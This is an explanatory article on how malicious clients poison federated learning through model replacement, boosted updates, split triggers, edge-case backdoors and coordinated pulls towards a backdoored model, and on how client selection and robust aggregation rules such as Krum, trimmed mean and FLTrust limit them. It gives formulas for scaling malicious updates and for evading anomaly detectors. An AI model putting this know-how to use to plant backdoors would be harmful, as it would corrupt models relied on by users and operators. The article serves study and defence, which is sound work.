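# How malicious clients attack federated learning, and how client selection changes their success

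## What is federated learning, and who decides which clients take part?

Federated learning trains a machine learning model on data that stays with its owners. A central server sends copies of a shared model, the global model, to devices or organisations called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting change in the model's parameters, called an update. The server combines the updates into a new global model and repeats the process. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with mobile phones in mind, because the photos and typed text on them are often too private or too large to upload. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) notes that Google has since used the method for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple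 for speech recognition in Siri, and the Chinese bank WeBank for credit risk.

Because the server never sees the clients' data, it cannot check what a client trained on, or whether it trained at all. Anyone who controls a few clients can therefore send back harmful changes, an attack known as poisoning. But a client affects the global model only in the rounds for which the server picks it, so the selection rule influences how much damage a given number of malicious clients can do.

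### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, also comes from McMahan and colleagues. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) divides a round into five steps. First, the server selects a sample of eligible clients; to be eligible, a phone might have to be charging, idle and on unmetered wi-fi. The selected clients then download the current global model. Each runs stochastic gradient descent on its own data, repeatedly taking a small batch of examples and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the model's error on that batch. The server collects and combines the updates, sometimes dropping stragglers once enough clients have reported. Finally, it applies the combined update to the global model.

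Write $w_t$ for the parameters of the global model at the start of round $t$, $S_t$ for the sample, $n_i$ for the number of training examples that client $i$ holds, and $\Delta_i$ for its update, the parameters after local training minus $w_t$. FedAvg then computes

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{i \in S_t} \frac{n_i}{\sum_{j \in S_t} n_j}\,\Delta_i .$$

This is a weighted average, where each client's weight is its number of examples divided by the total held by the clients in the sample. Suppose three sampled clients hold 100, 300 and 600 examples. Their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and if their updates to a parameter are +2, +1 and −1, the parameter changes by 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.6 = −0.1. McMahan and colleagues' printed pseudo-code instead divides by the total held by all clients, so its weights add up to one only when every client takes part.

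Five letters describe the size of a federation and of the threat to it:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | all clients |
| M | malicious clients among the N |
| K | clients that the server selects per round |
| F | malicious updates per round that an aggregation rule is set to tolerate |
| T | number of rounds |

M and F are easy to confuse. M is a property of the population that the server does not know, while F is a setting that the operator has to guess in advance. Notation also varies between papers. K is the total number of clients in McMahan and colleagues' paper, but the number of local training steps in Avent and colleagues' paper, which uses M for the number of clients per round.

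McMahan and colleagues gave efficiency as the reason for sampling only some clients in each round. In experiments from 2016, on models that are tiny by present standards, they divided a set of handwritten digits among 100 clients, 600 images each, and counted the rounds a network needed to reach 97% accuracy. With the images shuffled evenly, it took 316 rounds with one client per round, 87 with ten, and 70 with all 100. Going from ten clients to 100 saved 17 rounds but multiplied the traffic in each round by ten.

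They repeated the test after dividing the data so that most clients held only two of the ten digits. Training now took 3,275 rounds with one client per round, 664 with ten and 380 with all of them. Uneven data, which researchers call non-IID (for "not independent and identically distributed"), is data whose distribution differs from client to client. In practice, nearly all federated data is uneven. Avent and colleagues distinguish several forms of it. Clients may hold different labels, as when only some regions use a certain emoji. Examples with the same label may look different from place to place. The same input may also need different labels on different clients, since people finish the same sentence differently. And some clients have far more data than others.

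When clients hold different kinds of data, even honest clients send different updates. This makes attacks harder to detect, because an update far from the rest may come from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, such as the only client with photographs of kangaroos.

### Two decisions that often share a name

The server makes two decisions in every round. Before training, it selects which clients will take part (client selection). After training, it decides how much weight to give each returned update when combining them (aggregation). FedAvg selects clients at random and weights each update by the amount of data the client has. A defence can change either decision.

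Many papers use "selection" for both choosing clients and filtering their updates at aggregation. *A Snapshot of the Frontiers of Client Selection in Federated Learning* (Németh, Lozano and colleagues, 2022) includes under client selection a method that scores each returned model on test data held by the server and gives the poor ones less weight, as well as a well-known rule by Blanchard and colleagues that picks among updates the server has already received. *A Comprehensive Survey On Client Selections in Federated Learning* (Gouissem, Chkirbene and Hamila, 2023) also uses the word for isolating malicious participants. These methods all belong to aggregation. The distinction matters because the server can examine the update itself at aggregation, while at selection no update exists yet and the server has only what it knows about the client from elsewhere. However, a client left out at selection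 contributes nothing in that round, no matter how well its owner could have disguised the update.

A privacy measure called secure aggregation can prevent the server from making much of the second decision. Updates can reveal information about the data used to compute them, so some systems use this cryptographic protocol to show the server only the sum of the updates. In one version, two clients agree on a random number, called a mask, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each update then looks like noise on its own, but the masks cancel in the sum. Avent and colleagues note that existing protocols cannot enforce that a client's input is well formed. The server also cannot compare individual updates and discard unusual ones, at least not without further cryptography. It can still select clients, because selection happens before any update exists.

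### How servers choose

The two surveys between them describe five main kinds of selection rule:

- Uniform random selection, the FedAvg rule, gives each of the N clients the same chance K/N of entering the sample.
- Selection by reported loss favours clients on whose data the current model does badly, as in Power-of-Choice.
- Selection by estimated usefulness and speed, as in Oort, trades the likely value of a client's data against the time the client needs.
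- Selection by wireless channel quality favours clients with a good connection, often in combination with computing power, as in FedCS.
- Selection by past behaviour relies on a record of each client from earlier rounds, and some versions deliberately try clients with a short record now and then.

Gouissem and colleagues point out that random selection may pick slow clients, which hold up everyone else, or clients whose kind of data is already plentiful in the sample. The alternatives need information to do better, and much of it comes from the clients. In the general scheme that Németh and colleagues describe, the server requests a number from each client, the client computes it from its own local information, and the server uses these numbers to choose. Németh and colleagues add that this kind of selection creates a new vulnerability, because malicious clients can change their behaviour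 or their data to look more attractive. Clients can't influence a uniform draw in this way, because it ignores everything they report. However, the draw includes only available clients, so a device that is always plugged in and online will be in the pool more often than an ordinary phone.

### Millions of phones, or a few hospitals

How much this matters depends on the kind of federation. Avent and colleagues give typical orders of magnitude for training across devices: a population of a million to ten billion devices, 50 to 5,000 selected per round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. A given phone will probably take part in training a model at most once. These systems also don't use client identifiers, and 5% or more of the selected devices can be expected to drop out before they report.

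Federated learning among organisations such as hospitals or banks is called cross-silo, as opposed to cross-device. It usually involves no more than a hundred clients, according to *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022). The server can identify each client, connections are reliable, and Shejwalkar and colleagues treat it as normal for every client to train in every round, so K = N. Client selection then has no effect, and a malicious hospital can attack in all T rounds.

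The more sophisticated selection rules are best suited to federations that are large enough to need sampling but small enough for the server to recognise its clients. When every client takes part, there is little to select. Among a hundred million anonymous phones, a rule based on past behaviour has almost no history to use, because most devices never return.

### The attacker

An attacker can get malicious clients by taking over genuine ones or registering fake ones. Multiple fake clients controlled by one attacker are called sybils. Avent and colleagues observe that sybils are harder to detect in federated learning than elsewhere because the server cannot look at anyone's data.

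Researchers disagree about how large M can realistically get. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that earlier work on untargeted attacks typically assumed that 20 to 50% of clients were malicious. For an app with a billion installations, even 25% would mean 250 million phones. They proposed much lower ceilings for federations of devices: 0.1% of clients if the attacker only tampers with data, and 0.01% if the attacker must break into the software. They based these figures on published surveys and conversations with practitioners, not on counts of real attacks, and assumed that the operator keeps fake accounts out. For the same app, 0.01% is still 100,000 phones, which would cost $2.5 million at the $25 per device they quote, before any engineering. The ceiling is no longer justified if registering a fake client costs almost nothing.

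The two percentages differ because there are two ways to poison. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples, for instance by relabelling every handwritten 1 as a 7, and the client's regular software computes the update. In model poisoning, the attacker writes the update directly and can send any numbers. Theoretical papers call a client that can do this Byzantine. Data poisoning is weaker because the update must still be one that training could have produced. Shejwalkar and colleagues illustrate this limit with the function max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is always 0 or 1. No training data can make that gradient 50, but an attacker who writes the update can enter 50 directly. Most of the literature therefore considers model poisoning the more serious threat, including *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (Liang, Wang and colleagues,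 2023). Model poisoning is also harder to carry out, because the attacker must control the device's software and not just the data it records.

Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker who controls a client's software sees the current global model when the server selects that client, but has only an outdated copy between selections. Attackers normally cannot access honest clients' data, though they can use the data on captured clients as a substitute. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the aggregation rule. According to P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning*, an attacker who stays in the federation can go from knowing almost nothing about the model to knowing it fully. Malicious clients may act alone or coordinate, either within one round or across rounds.

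Avent and colleagues also include the participation rate, or how often an attacker can inject an attack, in their table of attacker capabilities. They treat it as a consequence of the setting, low among phones and high among organisations. That is reasonable when clients are drawn uniformly, but under the other selection rules attackers may be able to raise their participation rate.

Untargeted poisoning is meant to lower the model's accuracy in general. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output on certain inputs and barely changes its output on others; papers often call backdoors "targeted" attacks. In an example from Avent and colleagues, adding a small visual mark to a picture of a green car makes the model label it a bird. Other backdoors need no added mark because they exploit a naturally occurring feature, for example by making the model mislabel every green car.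 The two aims overlap, since a backdoor tied to a feature that all inputs share would lower accuracy in general.

Researchers measure an untargeted attack by how much accuracy the global model loses on ordinary test data, compared with the same training run without the attacker. An operator of a deployed system has no attack-free run for comparison. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of a model that would have reached 85% accuracy but reaches only 78 to 82% under attack. The provider may well conclude that this is the best the data allows. For a backdoor, the main measure is the attack success rate, the share of the attacker's test inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. Researchers also need to check ordinary accuracy, because a backdoor that visibly damages the model is likely to be found. For attacks on client selection, the success rate is the share of runs in which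 the attacker gets the intended client into the sample or keeps it out. A high rate shows that the attacker got the opportunity, but researchers still have to measure the harm to the model separately.

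## How can a few malicious clients steer a plain average?

FedAvg puts no limit on the size of an update, so a single client in the sample can move the global model almost anywhere. For example, a round might have K = 10 clients of equal weight, nine of them honest and each sending +0.1 for one parameter. If the tenth client were honest and also sent +0.1, the average would be +0.1. An attacker who wants an average of −0.1 instead needs the ten updates to add up to −1.0. The honest updates add up to +0.9, so the attacker has to send −1.9, which is 19 times the size of an honest update.

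The same calculation works for all parameters at once. If $T$ is the average update the attacker wants, the malicious client sends

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = K\,T - \sum_{\text{honest } i \in S_t} \Delta_i .$$

Multiplying by K makes up for the division by K in the average, and the second term cancels whatever the honest clients send. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) proves that no linear combination of updates can withstand even one malicious client. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (Blanco-Justicia, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020) gives a short version of the proof for weighted sums, where the attacker divides by its own weight instead of multiplying by K. If three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples are weighted by their number of examples, the smallest must multiply the change it wants by 10, but the largest only by about 1.7.

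An attacker normally can't see the honest updates, but Blanco-Justicia and colleagues point out that it can estimate their sum late in training, because updates are then small and change little between rounds. A client that also took part in the previous round can subtract its own contribution from the last change in the global model and use the rest as its estimate.

A server that checks the size of each update would easily spot the attacker in the example, since nine updates have size 0.1 and one has size 1.9. Under secure aggregation, however, the server sees only the sum, −1.0, which ten honest clients sending −0.1 each would also produce. An attacker with several clients in the sample can also reach the same sum with smaller updates. Two malicious clients out of ten need to send −0.9 each, and five need to send only −0.3 each.

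### Replacing the global model

*How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) introduces a backdoor attack called model replacement, which exploits this weakness. The attacker trains a copy of the current global model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoor examples until the copy, X, handles both. The attacker then scales up the difference between X and the global model so that, after averaging, the new global model is approximately X.

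Their server combines updates as follows, in the letters used here:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i \in S_t} \Delta_i .$$

The global learning rate η is a server setting that controls how far the model moves in each round. If η = N/K, this is the plain average. Setting $w_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the malicious update gives

$$\Delta_{\text{mal}} = \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t) - \sum_{\text{honest } i \in S_t} \Delta_i \;\approx\; \frac{N}{\eta}(X - w_t).$$

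The approximation on the right holds when the honest updates roughly cancel out, as they do once the model has nearly converged. They don't cancel out in the ten-client example, where X − w is −0.1 and the attacker would therefore send −1.0. The nine honest updates of +0.1 bring the average to −0.01, so the attack mostly fails. If the honest updates summed to zero, the average would be exactly −0.1.

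The attacker may need to scale its update by more than K. In one of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' experiments, N was 100, K was 10 and η was 1. Each round therefore moved the model by a tenth of the average update, and the attacker had to scale its update by 100.

They tested the attack on two models that are small by present standards. The first, an image classifier with 2.7 million parameters, was trained on small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset by 100 clients, ten per round. The attacker wanted it to label certain cars, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall, as birds. The second, a next-word predictor with 10 million parameters, was trained on the posts of 83,293 Reddit users, 100 per round. The attacker wanted it to complete a particular sentence with a particular word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

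In the first test, the researchers put one malicious client into a single round. The backdoor's success rate immediately reached almost 100% and then gradually declined, while accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop. In a second test, the server chose clients at random. On images, controlling 1% of clients was as effective as poisoning the data of 20%. On text, controlling 0.01% of clients, about eight users, gave an average success rate of 50% over 100 rounds. Data poisoning needed 2.5% of clients for a similar effect, which would be about 2,080 users, although the paper's introduction gives 400.

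Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, object that model replacement requires a model close to convergence and near-perfect knowledge of settings such as the number of users. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes it as less realistic than poisoning over many rounds. The objection about knowing the settings seems too strong. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the backdoor still worked well when they scaled by less than the formula requires, and that scaling by more did not break the model. An attacker who doesn't know N and η can therefore raise the scaling factor from round to round and measure the result.

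The size of the scaled update is a bigger problem for the attacker when the server can inspect individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' answer was to train X with a penalty for looking unusual:

$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{class}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{ano}} .$$

The first term counts errors on ordinary and backdoor examples. The second measures whatever the server's detector measures, such as distance from the global model, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The attacker must know or guess which detector the server uses. Uneven data across clients makes it easier to evade the detector, since honest updates already differ widely.

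### Changing only the data

The attack is least conspicuous when the malicious client does not scale its update. Label flipping, a kind of data poisoning that relabels training examples, produces an update of normal size, so its influence on the average is also normal. If the malicious client in the ten-client example sends −0.1 instead, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.08. The attacker would need six such clients among the ten to make the average negative.

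Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, tested a narrow form of this on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes. One of their ten clients was malicious, and all ten trained in every round. The malicious client added 1,000 copies of one sandal picture, labelled as a sneaker, to its training data, but the global model still classified the sandal correctly. In ordinary training, with all the data in one place, about 50 poisoned examples can be enough for such an attack.

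Scaling up the update from this mislabelled data did not solve the problem either. It damaged the global model because it amplified everything the client had learned along with the one wrong label.

### Boosting a single update and keeping it plausible

Bhagoji and colleagues' own attack therefore amplifies only the malicious part. In the basic version, the client trains only on the sandal picture with its wrong label, then multiplies the update by ten to make up for its one-tenth weight. In the same ten-client setting, with the malicious client guaranteed a place, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with high confidence after the third round. It still learned to classify other pictures well.

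But the malicious update would not have survived an inspection. Bhagoji and colleagues considered two checks that a server could run: whether the model does much worse on test data after adding just this client's update, and whether the update is unusually far from the others. The basic attack failed both. They then gave the attacker a training objective with three parts:

$$\lambda\,L_{\text{target}} + L_{\text{train}} + \rho\,\lVert \Delta_{\text{mal}} - \bar{\Delta}_{\text{prev}} \rVert .$$

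$L_{\text{target}}$ is the error on the wrong label the attacker wants, boosted by λ = 10. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the ordinary error on the client's correctly labelled data, which keeps its model accurate. The last term, with the small weight ρ, keeps the update close to the combined update of the other clients in the previous round. This version passed the accuracy check in 10 of 15 rounds when the server tolerated a ten-point gap in accuracy. Another version alternates between training on the wrong label and boosting the result, and taking ten steps to make the update look normal again. It passed both checks in almost every round, and the global model gave the wrong label with high confidence from the second round on.

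These results depend heavily on the attacker's guaranteed place in every round. Bhagoji and colleagues also ran the attack with 100 clients, one of them malicious, from which the server drew ten at random each round. The basic attack still succeeded by the end of training, but the wrong label was not present in every round because some rounds included only honest clients. The disguised version did less well than before because each client now had fewer examples, which left the attacker with less correctly labelled data for keeping its model accurate.

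Bagdasaryan and colleagues criticised the attack for requiring the attacker to take part in every round, while Bhagoji and colleagues replied that model replacement does not work before the model has converged. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues consider one wrong label nearly harmless to a real service, though they note that the same techniques can target a whole class of inputs.

### Splitting the trigger among clients

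An attacker who controls several clients can give each one a different task. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2019, the attacker cuts a trigger, such as a pattern of pixels, into pieces. Each malicious client trains on pictures that show only its own piece. The global model learns to respond to the whole pattern even though no client trained on it, and the attacker later uses that pattern to activate the backdoor.

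Fang and Chen (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning*, call it unrealistic that the DBA experiments guaranteed a certain number of malicious clients a place in each round. They instead drew clients at random from a federation of 20, four of them malicious. On CIFAR-10, DBA still got past all three tested defences that try to clean the global model after aggregation. So did their own attack, which avoids scaling and instead flips the signs of the roughly 1% of parameters that matter least to normal accuracy. But a fifth of the clients were malicious, 200 times the highest share that Shejwalkar and colleagues considered realistic for phones.

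Splitting a trigger also sets a minimum number of malicious clients. DBA needs nine clients for a trigger with nine pieces. A later variant, FCBA, assigns a separate client to each combination of pieces, excluding the empty set and the full trigger, so it needs $2^9 - 2 = 510$. *SADBA* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) removes this constraint by spreading the combinations evenly over however many clients the attacker has, even if there is only one. It also places the trigger where it makes each picture most similar to the target class, and has the malicious clients coordinate how long they train so that none falls behind.

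The attacker needs at least one client, or 1% of a federation of 100, to distribute the trigger, but this minimum doesn't guarantee that the backdoor will work. In the experiments with 100 clients, the server selected ten at random per round, and each malicious client attacked only once. The researchers counted rounds from the poisoning, so the results apply to attackers who have already been selected and sent their poisoned updates. Fifty rounds later on Fashion-MNIST, SADBA's four-piece trigger worked on 49% of test inputs, against 31% for FCBA. SADBA also outperformed DBA on CIFAR-10 in a larger federation, whose size the paper gives as both 400 and 500 clients. SADBA still scales up its updates, as in model replacement, and trains them with the same kind of penalty for looking unusual, to help them evade a server's detector.

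### Backdoors on rare inputs

Honest clients weaken a backdoor when their data contradicts it. If many clients have correctly labelled pictures of green cars, their updates keep training the model to label green cars correctly. Wang and colleagues avoid this by choosing inputs that hardly any clients have. They call a set of examples "edge-case" if each input has a probability of at most p in the overall data, for some small p greater than zero. They exclude p = 0 because inputs that never occur in normal data are easier to detect. In one of their examples, the model labels Southwest Airlines aeroplanes as trucks. In another, it labels positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

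With such inputs, an attacker can succeed with poisoned data alone, by mixing rare examples with ordinary ones and training normally. An attacker that also controls the software can train for longer than honest clients and repeatedly pull its model back to within a fixed distance of the global model, so that the update never exceeds the server's size limit. A third version also scales the update, as in model replacement, but keeps it within the same distance.

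Wang and colleagues report that their attacks succeeded on image, handwriting and text tasks when 0.5 to 1% of all users were malicious. That percentage is a share of users, not of the rounds in which they trained, so it isn't directly comparable with Bhagoji and colleagues' single attacker among ten. Wang and colleagues also proved that detecting a backdoor is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. The proof doesn't settle whether a server can find the backdoors that attackers would actually plant. In practice, honest clients with rare data look similar to these attackers, so a filter that removes one group tends to remove the other.

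### Pulling towards a single model

*XMAM* (2022) notes that a group of colluding clients can plant a backdoor over several rounds without model replacement. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (Lai, Khalil and colleagues, 2025) presents a systematic version of this attack, called CollaPois. The attacker pools the data of all its clients and trains one backdoored model X in advance. Whenever the server selects a malicious client, the client sends the difference between X and the current global model, multiplied by a random factor between 0.9 and 1. The random factor makes it harder for the server to work out X.

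The attackers may enlarge an update only when it has become so small that it would help the server work out X, not to outweigh the honest updates. In a plain average of 56 clients, an ordinary malicious update covers only about 1/56 of the remaining distance to X. However, all malicious updates pull towards the same point, while honest ones pull in different directions and partly cancel, more so when the data is more uneven. Five honest updates of +0.1 and four of −0.1 add up to +0.1, so in the ten-client example the attacker could then reach an average of −0.1 by sending −1.1 instead of −1.9. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports the same tendency for model replacement: the more similar the clients' data, the more the attacker has to amplify its update.

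Lai and colleagues derived a formula for the number of malicious clients needed to move the model towards X in a round:

$$M \;\ge\; \frac{2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}{a + b + 2 - \sigma^2 - \mu^2}\,N .$$

In the formula, a and b are the limits of the random factor, 0.9 and 1. The formula assumes the worst case for the attacker, in which all honest clients' updates oppose the attack to some degree. μ is the average angle, in radians, between these updates and the line of the attack, and σ is the spread of these angles. If all the honest updates point directly against the attack, μ and σ are zero and the attacker needs 51% of clients. The required share falls as the angles grow.

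The formula underestimates how many malicious clients are needed at large angles, because it replaces the cosine of each angle β with the approximation 1 − β²/2. That approximation reaches zero at 81 degrees, where the true cosine is still about 0.16. If all honest updates were at that angle, the formula would require no malicious clients, while the exact cosine gives about 14%. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula that a small number of malicious clients is enough.

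Those experiments used 5,600 clients to classify the sentiment of tweets and 3,400 to recognise handwritten characters. Each client had a 1% chance of selection per round, so the attackers were not guaranteed a place. When 1% of clients were malicious, the attack's average success rate on handwriting was 91%. On tweets, the success rate was about 26% higher than for data poisoning, the best of the older attacks. When 0.5% were malicious (28 of the 5,600 tweet clients), the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time on 15% of honest clients, even with robust training methods.

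Uneven data helped the attack only slightly. The attack's average success rate was 83.3% when the data was most uneven and 79.9% when it was nearly even, and the trend reversed slightly under one of the three training methods. Most of the attack's power therefore seems to come from the clients' coordination.

Uneven data more clearly affected which clients suffered. Some training methods in these experiments adapt the global model to each client, so the same backdoor can be strong on one device and weak on another. On the handwriting task, Lai and colleagues found that the attack's success rate was 98% among the worst-hit 1% of honest clients and 32% among the least affected half. They ranked clients partly by the attack's success on them, which exaggerates the gap. But the worst-hit clients were also those whose mix of labels was closest to that of the attacker's pooled data.

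## How do robust aggregation rules limit a malicious update?

Robust aggregation rules limit how much influence a client can gain over the global model by sending a large update. They cap the size of each update, ignore values far from the others, or check updates against clean data that the server holds. Under plain averaging, nine honest updates of +0.1 give +0.1, but adding one malicious update of −1.9 changes the average to −0.1.

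### Capping the size of updates

Before averaging, the server can shrink every update that is longer than some limit c:

$$\Delta_i \;\to\; \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\right)\Delta_i .$$

With c = 0.1, the malicious update becomes −0.1 and the average is 0.08; with c = 0.5, the average is 0.04. The update keeps its direction, so it still shifts the average in the attacker's favor, but one malicious client among K equally weighted clients can contribute at most c/K to the average in any round.

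The operator doesn't have to guess how many clients are malicious, but does have to choose c, the limit on update size. A strict limit also shrinks honest updates, while a loose one lets an attacker who is selected often do a lot of damage over many rounds.

### Taking the middle values

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) is the usual reference for two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median sorts the K values that clients sent for a parameter and takes the middle one, or the average of the middle two if K is even. The trimmed mean drops the F lowest and F highest values and averages the rest:

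$$\text{TM}_p = \frac{1}{K-2F}\sum_{j=F+1}^{K-F} \Delta_{(j),p} ,$$

where $\Delta_{(j),p}$ is the j-th smallest value for parameter p. In the test case with F = 1, the trimmed mean drops −1.9 and one of the +0.1s, and the remaining eight values average +0.1. The median is also +0.1. Sending −1,900 instead of −1.9 would change neither result.

If at most F values are malicious, any malicious value that survives the trimming lies between two honest values or equals one of them. The attacker can therefore move the result only within the range of the honest values. The geometric median applies a similar idea to whole updates by finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of them.

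### Choosing whole updates

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) introduced Krum in *Machine Learning with Adversaries*, the published version of *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*. Krum selects one update and discards all the others. It gives each update a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} \lVert \Delta_i - \Delta_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ contains the K − F − 2 other updates nearest to update i. The update with the lowest score becomes the aggregate. With K = 10 and F = 1, each score covers seven neighbours. An honest update has seven identical neighbours and scores 0. The malicious one is 2.0 away from every other update and scores 7 × 2.0² = 28, so Krum returns +0.1.

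When Krum scores an update, it ignores the updates farthest from it, because two colluding attackers could otherwise manipulate the scores. Suppose eight honest clients send +0.1, one attacker sends −9.8 and another sends −1. The average of all ten updates is −1, and the average of a set of points always has the smallest total squared distance to them. A rule that chose the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others would therefore choose the second attacker's. With F = 2, Krum adds up the squared distances to only the six nearest updates. Each honest update then scores 0 and the second attacker's scores 7.26, so Krum chooses an honest update, which has the lowest score.

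Multi-Krum uses more of the honest clients' work than Krum does. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, the server runs Krum, sets the chosen update aside, repeats this on the remaining updates until it has chosen m, and averages those m updates. With m = 5, the test case again gives +0.1. A faster version computes the scores once and averages the m updates with the lowest scores. The original paper left open whether this shortcut was safe, and *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) later proved a guarantee for a slightly modified form.

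Since Krum adds up squared differences over all parameters, an attacker can hide a large change in one of them. Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest updates typically differ by 0.01 in each, so their squared distance is 1,000,000 × 0.01² = 100. If a malicious update resembles an honest one except for a shift of 1 in a single parameter, its squared distance from other honest updates is about 101. The shift is a hundred times the usual difference but barely affects the Krum score.

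Bulyan, a rule from 2018, addresses this by combining the two approaches. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes it, the server first runs a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select θ = K − 2F updates. For each parameter, it then finds the median of the selected values and averages the θ − 2F values closest to that median:

$$\text{Bulyan}_p = \frac{1}{\theta - 2F}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{M}_p} \Delta_{i,p} ,$$

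where $\mathcal{M}_p$ is the set of those closest values. With K = 10 and F = 1, Bulyan selects eight updates and averages six values per parameter, which gives +0.1. Even if −1.9 were among the eight, the rule would drop it for being farthest from the median.

### Comparing updates with the server's own

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues introduced in 2020, requires the server to have a small clean dataset. In each round, the server trains on this data to compute its own update, $\Delta_0$. It then gives each client a trust score $t_i$ based on the angle between the two updates, and combines the updates as follows:

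$$t_i = \max\big(0, \cos(\Delta_i, \Delta_0)\big), \qquad \text{FLTrust} = \frac{1}{\sum_j t_j}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\Delta_i .$$

The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The rule gives no weight to an update that points away from the server's, and rescales all others to the length of the server's update. If the server's update is +0.1, the nine honest clients get a trust score of 1, the malicious client gets 0, and the result is +0.1.

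FLTrust's protection depends on the quality of its trusted data. If that data were unrepresentative and produced an update of −0.05, only the malicious client would have a positive trust score, so FLTrust would discard all nine honest updates and return −0.05.

### How many malicious updates each rule tolerates

The table shows each rule's output in the test case and the largest F the rule can handle when the server selects ten clients. For rules that require a value of F, the test case uses F = 1.

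| Rule | Output | Requirement | Largest F for K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.1 | no malicious updates | 0 |
| Size limit c = 0.1 | +0.08 | no setting for F | no fixed limit |
| Coordinate-wise median | +0.1 | K > 2F | 4 |
| Trimmed mean | +0.1 | K > 2F | 4 |
| Krum | +0.1 | K > 2F + 2 | 3 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 5 | +0.1 | K > 2F + 2 + m | 1 |
| Bulyan | +0.1 | K ≥ 4F + 3 | 1 |
| FLTrust, server's update +0.1 | +0.1 | representative trusted data | no fixed limit |

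Some papers give a higher limit for Krum. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) analyses a version that includes one more neighbour in each score and requires only K > 2F, so it tolerates four malicious updates out of ten. Bulyan needs four more clients in the sample for each additional malicious update, while the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Multi-Krum need two. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) excludes Bulyan from its experiments with five malicious clients out of ten because Bulyan would have needed at least 23 clients.

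These limits apply to the clients sampled in each round, not to the whole population. If 1% of 1,000 clients are malicious, those ten could fill a sample of ten, though this is unlikely. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, point out that once a sample contains more than F malicious clients, they can control the output and the guarantees no longer hold. When the server selects only one client per round, comparing updates offers no protection.

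Setting F as high as possible leaves the trimmed mean with few values to average. With K = 10, it uses eight values per parameter if F = 1, but only two if F = 4. The operator doesn't know the true number of malicious updates, so *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) analyses rules whose F may differ from that number.

### A formal measure of robustness

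Allouah and colleagues proposed a criterion in 2023 that makes it possible to compare rules. An aggregation rule A is (F, κ)-robust if, for any K updates and any group S of K − F of them,

$$\lVert A(\Delta_1,\ldots,\Delta_K) - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\lVert \Delta_i - \bar{\Delta}_S \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\bar{\Delta}_S$ is the average of the group. The inequality must hold for every such group because the server doesn't know which clients are honest. The output can therefore differ from the honest average by at most √κ times the honest updates' standard deviation, so a smaller κ is better.

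In the test case, the honest updates are identical, so their spread is zero and a robust rule has to return exactly +0.1. The median, the trimmed mean and Krum all do. A fixed size limit reduces the damage but still returns 0.08, so it fails the criterion for every κ.

Allouah and colleagues proved the following values of κ, where r = F/(K − 2F). The values for Krum apply to their modified version of it.

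| Rule | Guaranteed κ | K = 10, F = 1 | K = 10, F = 3 | K = 10, F = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 0.84 | 7.9 | 36 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + r)² | 5.1 | 12.3 | 36 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 6.8 | 10.5 | 18 |
| Lowest possible for any rule | r | 0.13 | 0.75 | 2 |

The guarantees weaken well before a rule reaches its limit. With one malicious update out of ten, the trimmed mean misses the honest average by at most 0.92 standard deviations. With four, the bound is six standard deviations, although actual errors may be smaller.

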